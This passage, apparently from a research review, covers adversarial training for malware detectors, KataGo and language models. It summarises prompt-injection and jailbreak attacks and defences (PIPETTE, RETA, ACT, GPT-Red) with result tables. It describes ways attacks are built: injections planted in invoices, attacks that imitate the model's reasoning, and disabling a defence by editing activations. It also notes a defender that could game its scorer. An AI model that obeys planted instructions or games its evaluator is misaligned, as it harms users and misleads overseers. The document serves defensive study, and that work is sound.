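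The researchers also trained the models differently across fields, which makes the results harder to compare. They recomputed the botnet attacks during training but used stored examples for malware. The malware detector was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and it has no gradients for PGD to follow, so they made the PGD examples on a separate neural network. These choices may have made PGD less useful, but they can't explain all the malware results, because stored AIMED examples worked well and the constrained attack, which needs no gradients, also failed.

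The botnet result is also less realistic than it sounds. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no problem-space attack on botnet detectors, so they changed features within the rules instead of sending altered traffic across a network. An attacker who can change the traffic in ways that FENCE doesn't model might still get past a detector that scored 100%.

### The detector and its features

Whether adversarial training works depends on more than the attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) varied the data, the features, the type of detector and the training settings in experiments on Android malware.

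They found that the detector's architecture strongly affects how it adapts. A linear detector has only one weight per feature, so adjusting it for a new adversarial example can undo an earlier adjustment, while a more flexible model has more room to keep both. Training also worked better with a small set of mostly nonzero features than with a large set of mostly zeros, as long as the model and the attack suited each other. The proportion of adversarial examples in the training data set the balance between robustness and accuracy on ordinary apps.

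Realistic examples helped preserve ordinary accuracy but improved robustness only under some conditions. It mattered more that training and the real attack involved the same features, which agrees with what Dyrmishi and colleagues saw in the botnet data. The two studies differ somewhat on whether more adversarial examples help. Bostani and colleagues found that they can bring a meaningful gain, but Dyrmishi and colleagues were adding examples of a kind that had hardly helped to begin with.

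Bostani and colleagues also criticise how researchers report results. A high score after adversarial training may reveal little about the training's effect if the detector was already robust. In the botnet table, for example, the Rbot and Neris detectors both reached 100%, but Rbot gained 15 points and Neris gained 100. Another common mistake is to assume that an attacker with perfect knowledge of the model is always the worst case. This assumption can fail because of gradient masking, for example.

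### New capabilities and changing data

A malware developer can find a better way to use existing tricks or acquire new ones. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by calling the available changes the attacker's capability set and the method of choosing among them the strategy. In the terms used for images, the capability set defines the perturbation set and the strategy is the attack algorithm.

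The capability set consists of code fragments from harmless Android apps, which the attacker can add to a malicious one. A program called REPLICANT learns by trial and error which fragments to add and when to submit the app to the detector. In the main experiments, it received only the detector's verdict, "harmless" or "malicious". Across seven detectors and three sets of features, an average of 78.8% of its attacks succeeded.

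The researchers then trained detectors on a version of REPLICANT with full access to the model, and compared them with detectors trained on an earlier attack, APG. Both attacks used the same fragments. REPLICANT training cut both attacks' success rates to below 17%, while APG training left the detector over five times more vulnerable to REPLICANT. APG training protected poorly against an attack that searched the same changes more effectively, just as FGSM training can fail against PGD on images.

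A stronger search didn't solve the problem of new capabilities. When McFadden and colleagues let the attacker make changes that weren't used in training, robustness fell as the set of available changes grew.

Malware detectors need regular retraining, which can also affect their robustness. Developers often use active learning, in which they select informative new apps, have analysts label them and retrain the detector. McFadden and colleagues found that active learning restored an adversarially trained detector's performance on ordinary apps but reduced its robustness. Their modified method, robust active learning, maintained both performance and robustness.

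A developer who hardens a detector once and then updates it in the usual way would notice the lost robustness only by attacking the detector again, because its accuracy on new apps would still look good after each update. Tests on a fixed set of images wouldn't reveal this loss, because neither the images nor the model changes after training.

### Small datasets and simulated attackers

These studies are hard to compare with one another. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that there is no standard dataset of Windows programs for malware analysis. It compared four defences by testing each on 1,033 adversarial examples, which is a reasonable number for an experiment but very small compared with the variety of real malware.

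Some tests are much smaller. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) improves an attacker and a detector in turn. It reports results on 500 samples for each of three malware families, 250 malicious and 250 harmless. With so few harmless files, one false alarm is a rate of 0.4%, so the test can't show whether a detector meets the 0.1% limit that Lucas and colleagues used. The researchers also chose the three families because an existing attack had worked well on them. This makes sense for studying defences, but the results may not hold for other families.

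The attackers in all these experiments are programs that researchers wrote or borrowed, and they have fixed capabilities. For example, Lucas and colleagues could attack only 32-bit programs that weren't compressed or encrypted, a restriction criminals don't have. On the other hand, real antivirus products combine several kinds of analysis, including watching what a program does when it runs, so an attack that fools one of these detectors might not get past the whole product.

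### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Researchers can use Go to test a program against an attacker that keeps learning. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it had learned to exploit positions that KataGo evaluates poorly, in which stones are connected in a ring.

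Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, argue that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go. The program is already superhuman, the attacker has a limited number of legal moves, and playing well against an attacker doesn't conflict with playing well in general. The result of a game also determines whether an attack worked, so researchers don't have to choose a perturbation limit.

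KataGo's developer had started adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The versions trained on them never lost to the original opponent, but Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents that beat them. One of these used a different trick. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeated positions then stopped it from recapturing. The developer added examples of the new attacks to the training in February 2024, but the researchers trained another ring-based opponent that beat the May 2024 version.

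They also ran their own adversarial training for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest opponent and the rest against itself. Once its win rate stopped rising, they froze KataGo and trained the opponent to beat it.

Each round fixed the attack it targeted, at least when KataGo had some time to search. With 256 search visits per move (a measure of how much the program searches before it plays), KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous round's opponent, and it stayed resistant to earlier ones. But the next opponent could usually find another version of the ring attack, with a ring of a different size or position or different stones inside it. People see these variations as minor and can defend against all of them about equally well, whereas KataGo's defence against one version didn't reliably work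 against the next.

| Version of KataGo | Opponent | KataGo's search visits per move | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no adversarial training | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Opponent from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
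| After nine rounds | Separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |

The last two rows are for an opponent that had never played KataGo's intermediate versions. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, but it still found a ring attack. It did badly once KataGo searched more deeply, so the nine rounds had made attacks harder. A tester who had tried only this opponent, at 4,096 visits, might have concluded that the defence worked, but the ninth-round opponent had a stronger attack and won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

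Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, and an adapted ring attack beat it in 78% of games. They suspect self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

Nine rounds is very few compared with PGD training on images. In Go, the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side, which limited how many attacks the researchers could include. They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but they would need much faster ways to find new attacks. They also suggest a defence that keeps updating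 the program while an attacker tries to learn to beat it.

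## Experiments on language models

Language models have much the same weakness as KataGo, because an attacker can phrase one request in countless ways.

Attackers use text against these models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker's instructions arrive in an email or web page that the model reads. A model can deal with a jailbreak by refusing, but refusing in response to a prompt injection would stop the attacker and also leave the user's task undone. The model instead has to ignore the planted instructions and finish the task, often with information from the same email or page.

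Researchers who study prompt injection usually report both how often the model completes the user's task and the attack success rate, which here is the share of attacked tasks in which the model does what the attacker wants.

### Collecting attacks and teaching the right response

An attacker could hide an instruction to transfer money in an invoice sent to an assistant that reads invoices and makes payments. If a user asks for the month's total, the assistant should add up all the invoices, including the genuine amount on that one, and make no transfer.

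To train on this case, the developer needs an injection that works and a record of the correct behaviour. The injections can come from people, templates filled in by software, or a second language model. To get the correct behaviour, the developer can run the original model on the clean invoices and save what it does.

StruQ, a defence from 2024, then uses supervised learning to make the saved response more likely when the model reads the tampered invoice. SecAlign and its successor, Meta SecAlign, use preference learning, which takes two responses to the same tampered input and makes the one that does the user's task more likely relative to the one that obeys the attacker. All three defences build their training examples from templates or hand-designed injections, as He, Wang and colleagues point out in *PIPETTE* (2026).

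Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt the task itself and rewards it according to the result. The PIPETTE experiments use the reward

$$r = U\times(1-A)$$

where *U* is 1 if the model completes the user's task and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Both are otherwise 0, so the model earns the reward only by doing the first without the second. A common algorithm called GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

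$$\text{advantage}=\frac{r-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If two of eight attempts earn the reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

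Supervised learning and reinforcement learning can both make a model less useful. In supervised learning, the model copies recorded behaviour but gets no feedback when its own behaviour strays from the recording. Reinforcement learning provides that feedback, but only as a single score for a long series of actions. A model that ignores an injection but stops before finishing its task scores zero, the same as a model that follows the injection and transfers the money.

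### Why text has no simple perturbation set

An attacker who controls an email can replace all of its text, so changes to the text have no natural limit like the 8/255 per colour value used for images. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

Gradients also help attackers less than they do with images. They show how the loss would change if a token's numerical representation moved slightly, but an attacker can only replace whole tokens, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable. GCG, a well-known example, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a 20-token string, compared with a handful of PGD steps for an image.

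Running such an attack on every example at every stage of training would be far too slow, so developers of text defences have mostly trained on stored attacks.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The papers that introduced most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used gradients, some used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, and some used a genetic search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

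The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Three of the 12 had trained a model on attacks, and none of these held up:

| Defence | Intended to stop | Adaptive attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Prompt injection | Genetic search | 96%, against 2% on a static benchmark |
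| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |

The other nine relied on extra instructions, filters or hidden checks. The most resistant, a filter, let through 71% of attacks. Web agents seem to have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) adapted deceptive pop-ups to each defence and succeeded about 92% of the time on average, though none of those defences was an adversarially trained agent.

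Nasr and colleagues argue that the trained defences failed because they were trained on fixed examples. They note that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when new attacks were generated during training, and then only to attacks within the space that the training searched.

This explanation is plausible but only partly tested. The researchers didn't retrain StruQ or Meta SecAlign with in-loop attacks, so their results show that fixed examples weren't enough, but not that in-loop attacks would have been enough. The evidence that in-loop training works comes from experiments on images.

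The researchers gave the attacker a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so a success rate of 96% doesn't mean that a casual attacker would succeed 96% of the time. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, and they warn against ranking the defences by these rates.

The genetic search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A language model that passes an automated test may therefore still fail against a determined person. With images, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people do.

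### Adding attacks from a trained attacker

If templates are too narrow, a developer can train a second model to write attacks and add these to the training data. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tried this in a pilot experiment before developing their own defence, RETA. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a set of template attacks, then added attacks written by RL-Hammer, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write successful injections.

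The researchers tested the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The fixed attacks came from five families that they had kept out of the templates. The table gives all results as percentages.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Success of unseen fixed attacks | Success of genetic search | User's task completed under fixed attacks | Clean tasks completed |
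|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 57.5 | 44.5 | 61.9 |
| Templates and generated attacks | 19.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| The same, with task-alignment reasoning | 4.19 | 27.5 | 51.2 | 54.6 |

Training on the generated attacks lowered the average success rate of the fixed attacks by nearly 14 percentage points. But one of the five attack families became more successful, rising from 25.7% against the original model to 30.7% against the trained one. With 420 test cases, some of that rise could be chance, but there is no sign that training helped against this family. The average may also overstate the model's robustness to new attacks, because the generated attacks mostly followed two patterns that were also among the five test families. The test attacks were therefore less new to the model than the researchers intended.

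The trained model's completion rate on clean tasks was also 12 points lower, which is a large loss for a defence that the genetic search still defeated 40% of the time.

Task-alignment reasoning helped much more. Before each action, the model writes out whether the latest data contains anything that tries to redirect it, and whether its planned action follows from the user's request. The attacker can change the wording of an injection but not the user's request, so this check should depend less on what the injection looks like. It cut the success of the fixed attacks to 4.19% and recovered some of the lost usefulness. (The paper reports exactly the same pair of figures, 4.19% and 51.2%, for a differently trained model in another comparison, so one of the entries may be a copying mistake.)

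### When a more successful attacker trains a weaker defender

In the PIPETTE experiments, the same team tested whether a better attacker produces better training data. They compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, a newer attacker that also learns by reinforcement learning. Each attacked the original model on 560 training tasks, and the researchers saved every injection that worked. They trained defenders on each collection and tested them on 40 AgentDojo tasks against three unseen attacks. These were ChatInject, which is a fixed attack, the genetic search, and TAP, which explores a tree of rewritten injections and drops the weakest branches.

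PISmith succeeded against Qwen3-4B at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. PISmith supplied 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer supplied 4,282. After reinforcement learning, however, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks was weaker. The strongest unseen attack succeeded against it on 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the defender trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

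That is 19 tasks compared with 11. The researchers repeated the comparison with supervised learning and with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found gaps of only one or two tasks. PISmith's data produced the weaker defender in two of those three comparisons and the stronger one in the third. The results are good evidence that a high success rate in training doesn't guarantee a robust defender, but weak evidence that it makes the defender less robust.

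The likely reason is mode collapse, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning settles on a narrow set of outputs. If an attacker makes eight attempts and one works, GRPO gives that one an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. The next attempts resemble the one that worked and more of them succeed, so training does little to encourage other strategies. The attacker's success rate can climb while it applies the same strategy to more tasks. A developer may then have 7,000 attacks that use only a few strategies, worded differently.

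RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage varied attacks, but these measures apply to the text of the attacks rather than the strategy. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker could earn the reward for variety by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's incentive to explore shrinks once the attacker starts to succeed.

### A reward for new strategies

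PIPETTE-Red, an attacker designed by He and colleagues, gets a higher reward for strategies it hasn't used before. Whenever an injection works, a language model describes how the injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One strategy is to present the attacker's request as part of the user's task.

Software turns these descriptions into lists of numbers and looks for 32 recurring components, the "strategy dictionary". The method, dictionary learning, tries to rebuild each description from a few of these components. An injection that combines two known strategies therefore doesn't count as a new strategy.

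A second language model then judges how fully the dictionary explains each new injection, on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-\text{explained})$$

where success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't. A working injection that the dictionary explains at 0.75 earns 0.25, and one that it explains at 0.25 earns 0.75. An injection that fails earns nothing, however original it is, which stops the attacker from collecting rewards for nonsense. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the old strategies, so the attacker can't profit by returning to them.

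To check whether this broadened the collection, the researchers built dictionaries from each attacker's injections and measured how well they explained ChatInject, which none of the attackers had trained on. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving or fell after the first two rebuilds. PIPETTE-Red's scores reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B.

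The defenders improved too. The last two columns below show the success rate of the strongest unseen attack after each type of training.

| Model | Attacker | Training tasks broken (%) | Attacks collected | After reinforcement learning (%) | After supervised learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4 | 4,282 | 27.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8 | 7,132 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
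| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 70.5 | 8,299 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2 | 1,671 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.3 | 1,783 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41.1 | 2,112 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

The comparison between PISmith and PIPETTE-Red on Qwen3-4B is the most informative. The two attackers broke almost the same share of training tasks, but the strongest unseen attack succeeded less than half as often against the defender trained on PIPETTE-Red's collection. The greater variety of that collection is a good explanation, but it may not be the only one, because the collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled their attempts. He and colleagues don't claim that low coverage is the sole cause, and they haven't checked the language model's judgements of novelty against human ones.

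An earlier test of a similar reward, in the RETA experiments, gave a less clear result. The researchers divided the attacker's training into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% against the first defender to 25% against the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. Much of that fall comes from the high starting rate, and the two final defenders were only five points apart.

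### Zero to ten per cent

The full PIPETTE method also changes how the defender learns. It combines the written checks from RETA with reinforcement learning, and adds a reward for each token the model produces:

$$r_{\text{token}}=\log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(\text{token}\mid\text{told to follow it})}$$

During training, the developer knows where the injection is and can calculate both probabilities. If a token that continues the invoice total has a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, its score is about 1.1. A token that begins the transfer might have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5, for a score of about −2.3. These scores give the model some indication of which part of its response went wrong.

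This mattered mainly for usefulness. Supervised learning on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the low rates of 2.5% and 5.0% in the table, but it reduced the share of clean tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed by about a quarter, from 40.2% to 29.9%. With the full method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2% of clean tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed 64.9%, compared with 61.9% originally. There were only 97 clean tasks, so these gains amount to one task for Llama and three for Qwen.

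The researchers then ran TAP and the genetic search against three models, with up to about 250 attempts per task. They counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked.

| Model and defence | TAP success (%) | Genetic search success (%) | User's task completed, TAP / genetic search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 / 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 / 17.5 |
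| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 25.0 / 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 / 97.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 95.0 / 92.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 87.5 / 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in training only | 50.0 | 92.5 | 87.5 / 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 85.0 / 82.5 |

(SecOPD trains a model to act as it would if the injection weren't there. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model that OpenAI had already trained to give some sources of instructions priority over others.)

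These are large improvements, especially on GPT-OSS-20B, where the genetic search's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10.0% and the model lost very little usefulness. Qwen3.6-27B lost more, with its completion rate on users' tasks under attack falling by 7.5 to 10 percentage points.

With 40 tasks, though, one success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Even if the 40 were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The researchers instead chose tasks on which simpler attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B, which makes the test harder than a random sample for that model, but not necessarily for the others.

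The attacks may also have been too weak for these rates to be compared with those in other studies. The model that wrote the injections had only 4 billion parameters and wasn't told how PIPETTE works, so it could adapt only by seeing which attempts failed. The same genetic search succeeded against Meta SecAlign on 12.5% of tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with theirs. It succeeded against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B on only 17.5%, which left few successful attacks for a defence to prevent. These results don't show how PIPETTE would do against the stronger search or against several hundred people.

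The training and test tasks were different, but both used tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals were similar, such as moving money to another account.

The RETA paper reports a similar outcome for its final models. Across six adaptive attacks, the average success rate was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B, again with 40 tasks per model. On Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded less often against RETA than against Meta SecAlign, where the average was 12.5%, but RETA completed only 55.8% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign.

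In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. In others, it rejected harmless data that it needed for the user's task, even when there was no attack. The researchers found these failures by inspecting individual cases, which doesn't show how common they are.

### Training attacker and defender in turns

PIPETTE collects all its attacks against the original model, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after training. An obvious remedy is to keep updating both the attacker and the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, does this for jailbreaks. Its method, AdvGRPO, trains the attacker for a number of steps with the defender fixed, then trains the defender with the attacker fixed, and repeats. This is much closer to an in-loop attack than a stored collection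 of attacks is.

The defender could avoid every jailbreak by refusing every request, so the researchers mixed harmless requests into its training and rewarded helpful answers. They also gave no reward to responses that switched to a non-Latin script when the request was in English, because the defender could otherwise use such responses to fool the model that scored it.

The defenders were reportedly about as safe as those from competing methods and kept their general abilities. But the attacker's attacks became much less varied during training, and two published remedies didn't solve the problem. Updating the attacks keeps them relevant to the current model but doesn't ensure that they cover many strategies.

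### Training on activations

Some methods try to avoid the problem of listing attack texts by working on activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Latent adversarial training uses the min-max objective, but adds the change δ to the activations instead of the input:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

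Here *h* is the part of the network before the change and *g* is the part after it. Activations are continuous, so the developer can set a limit ε and follow the gradient, as they would with pixels. As with feature-space attacks on malware detectors, some changes within the limit may not correspond to any possible text, and some real attacks may move the activations further than the limit allows.

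Activation consistency training, or ACT, uses pairs of prompts instead. One is clean and the other contains an attack. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compare the activations at the last few tokens before the model starts to reply. These are typically about six formatting markers that are identical in both prompts. Training reduces

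$$\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{\text{shared tokens}}\big\|h_{\text{new}}(\text{attacked})-h_{\text{original}}(\text{clean})\big\|^2$$

so that the model starts its reply in nearly the same internal state as if the attack weren't there. The researchers compared this with a method that trains on outputs, called BCT, which teaches the model to reproduce its whole response to the clean prompt. Both methods used the same pairs of prompts, and both still needed examples of attacks.

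The two methods did well against most fixed prompt injections on five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers then tested adaptive attacks by training a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker made eight attempts per test input, and the attack counted as successful if any worked. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks succeeded less often against BCT than against ACT (4.4% compared with 29.6% on one benchmark), but adaptive attacks succeeded more often against BCT (57.4% compared with 37.0%).

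ACT also did better than BCT under adaptive attack on three of the other four models, though neither method gave Gemma-4-E4B-it much protection. BCT made Phi-4-reasoning more robust than ACT did, but the model lost much of its accuracy on clean tasks. On the other models, ACT usually reduced general ability slightly more than BCT did.

ACT cut the success rate of adaptive jailbreak attacks to nearly zero on three of the five models, using only about 100 training pairs per model. It may work partly because it acts before the model begins to reason. When the researchers replaced a defended model's reasoning with reasoning that already contained a decision to comply, ACT models still refused, while BCT models often complied.

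On Qwen3-8B, much of ACT's effect on jailbreaks came from a single direction in the activations. Adding it to the undefended model made the model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model removed most of the protection. When the direction was added at the strongest setting, the undefended model also refused about 21% of harmless requests, but at half that strength it refused almost none. Someone who can modify an open model while it runs could presumably use the same subtraction to disable the defence. Shah and colleagues didn't test attackers with such access, or agents that use tools.

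Like ACT, Circuit Breakers trains on activations, by pushing the model's internal state away from its usual path when a request is harmful. Nasr and colleagues beat this defence 100% of the time, which is a reason not to expect too much from training on activations. ACT has so far faced only attackers built on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is a much easier test.

### Retraining after a new attack

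A developer can also accept that new attacks will get through and try to block them quickly once they do. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for jailbreaks, using only a few examples of each attack. Software can generate variations on those examples, and the developer trains the defence on the enlarged set.

Rapid retraining suits text because the developer doesn't have to define a perturbation set or predict the next strategy, and the examples come from attacks that someone actually used. ACT needed only a small number of pairs, which suggests that an update can need little data.

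But the developer has to notice the attack first. If an injection goes undetected for ten days and retraining and testing take another three, the attacker has 13 days to use it. That may be tolerable for a chatbot that occasionally says something it shouldn't, but it is much less tolerable for an assistant that can make payments, because one success may be enough for the attacker. A successful injection can also be hard to spot, since the assistant may still complete the user's task.

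Each update can also weaken the model's defenses against old attacks or its performance on ordinary tasks. In the RETA pilot, after training on new attacks, one old family of attacks succeeded more often and the completion rate on clean tasks fell by 12 points. A developer who retrains every few weeks would need to retest the model on old attacks and ordinary tasks after each update. The Go experiments suggest that an attacker may need only a variation on the last attack to succeed again.

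## What AI developers report about their released models

Companies that build the largest language models can run experiments that few academic groups could afford. They can retrain a production model, give the attacker as much computing power as the model it attacks, and test on large private collections of tasks, whereas the final RETA and PIPETTE tests used 40 tasks. Developers' reports can therefore show whether adversarial training works on models that people use.

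A developer's report on its own model is weaker evidence in other ways. The developer chooses which tests to run and publish, and has a commercial interest in the results. Outsiders usually can't repeat the work because the company keeps the attacker and much of the training data private.

### An attacker that trains alongside its targets

OpenAI has published the fullest account. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company trained to write prompt injections and, to a lesser extent, jailbreaks. OpenAI trained the model, GPT-Red, from the weights of GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The paper calls this the largest safety training run ever documented.

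The attacker and several defenders learn at the same time, a method called self-play. One round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a defender and a task, such as researching a topic on the web.
2. It picks one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a single search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a password.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, looks at the response and revises. It then submits a final version.
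4. Software and other language models check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender reads the final attack and carries on with its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity check in step 4 matters because a model trained by reward may learn to break the rules. For example, the attacker could rewrite a settings file that only the user controls, and the defender would then learn to resist an attack no outsider could carry out. The rules limit GPT-Red to changing one tool response or a few unimportant files, such as a downloaded market report. Unlike most real attackers, GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response to a draft.

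In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack. In a trial with nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring its attacks to each defender. This is only indirect evidence that the attacks were varied. Wallace and colleagues rely mainly on trials like this one and on reading the attacks, whereas He and colleagues measured how many strategies their attacks covered.

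A smaller controlled experiment tested whether training the attacker helps. The researchers trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, the same kind of model that could also query the defender and revise its attacks, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender in the self-play run improved fastest and ended up the most robust to held-out attacks. This is some of the evidence for in-loop training that Nasr and colleagues lacked. However, most of the held-out attacks also came from trained attackers, which may have favoured the self-play defender.

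### Held-out tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections and mixed them into the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. The paper doesn't make clear how much GPT-Red adapted these attacks as GPT-5.6 changed, so this stage may have been closer to training on stored attacks than to self-play.

The researchers measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of the attacks, and kept the more successful half for testing. They also left out of training one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands.

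GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the held-out set. This is good evidence that its robustness extended beyond the attacks and tasks it was trained on. On the worst set, however, close to half of the attacks may have succeeded. Some of these may not be real failures, because the tests contain ambiguous cases and grading errors that can make a perfect score impossible.

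In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked several OpenAI models in an internal copy of scenarios from a public competition. It could query each model as it worked, and OpenAI's other safeguards were off. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. That is much lower than the failure rates on the held-out sets, probably in part because the exercise counted every attempt, while one of those sets contained only attacks that had already proved strong.

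The largest gain was against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as a decision it has already made. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In this test, the attacker acted as a user trying to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI.

### The same attacker in training and testing

GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and much of the evaluation. The evaluation on agentic coding, which was left out of training, tests whether GPT-5.6 can resist GPT-Red's methods in a new setting, but a different attacker might use other methods. Splitting the attacks by strength is a weaker test of generalisation, since both halves came from the same source and may use many of the same strategies.

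The imitation-reasoning test has this problem too. GPT-Red had learned to write such attacks during its own training, so GPT-5.6 had probably trained on similar ones. The rise to 95.9% is therefore good evidence that a developer can fix a known weakness, but much weaker evidence that the model can resist unforeseen attacks. Five of the six benchmarks in that part of the evaluation came from OpenAI's automated attackers. The sixth, TensorTrust, is a collection of attacks from an online game and came from outside OpenAI.

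The live exercise also gave GPT-5.6 an advantage over earlier models. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and learned from their weaknesses, but the paper doesn't list GPT-5.6 among its training opponents. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, as Tseng and colleagues did with their defended Go program.

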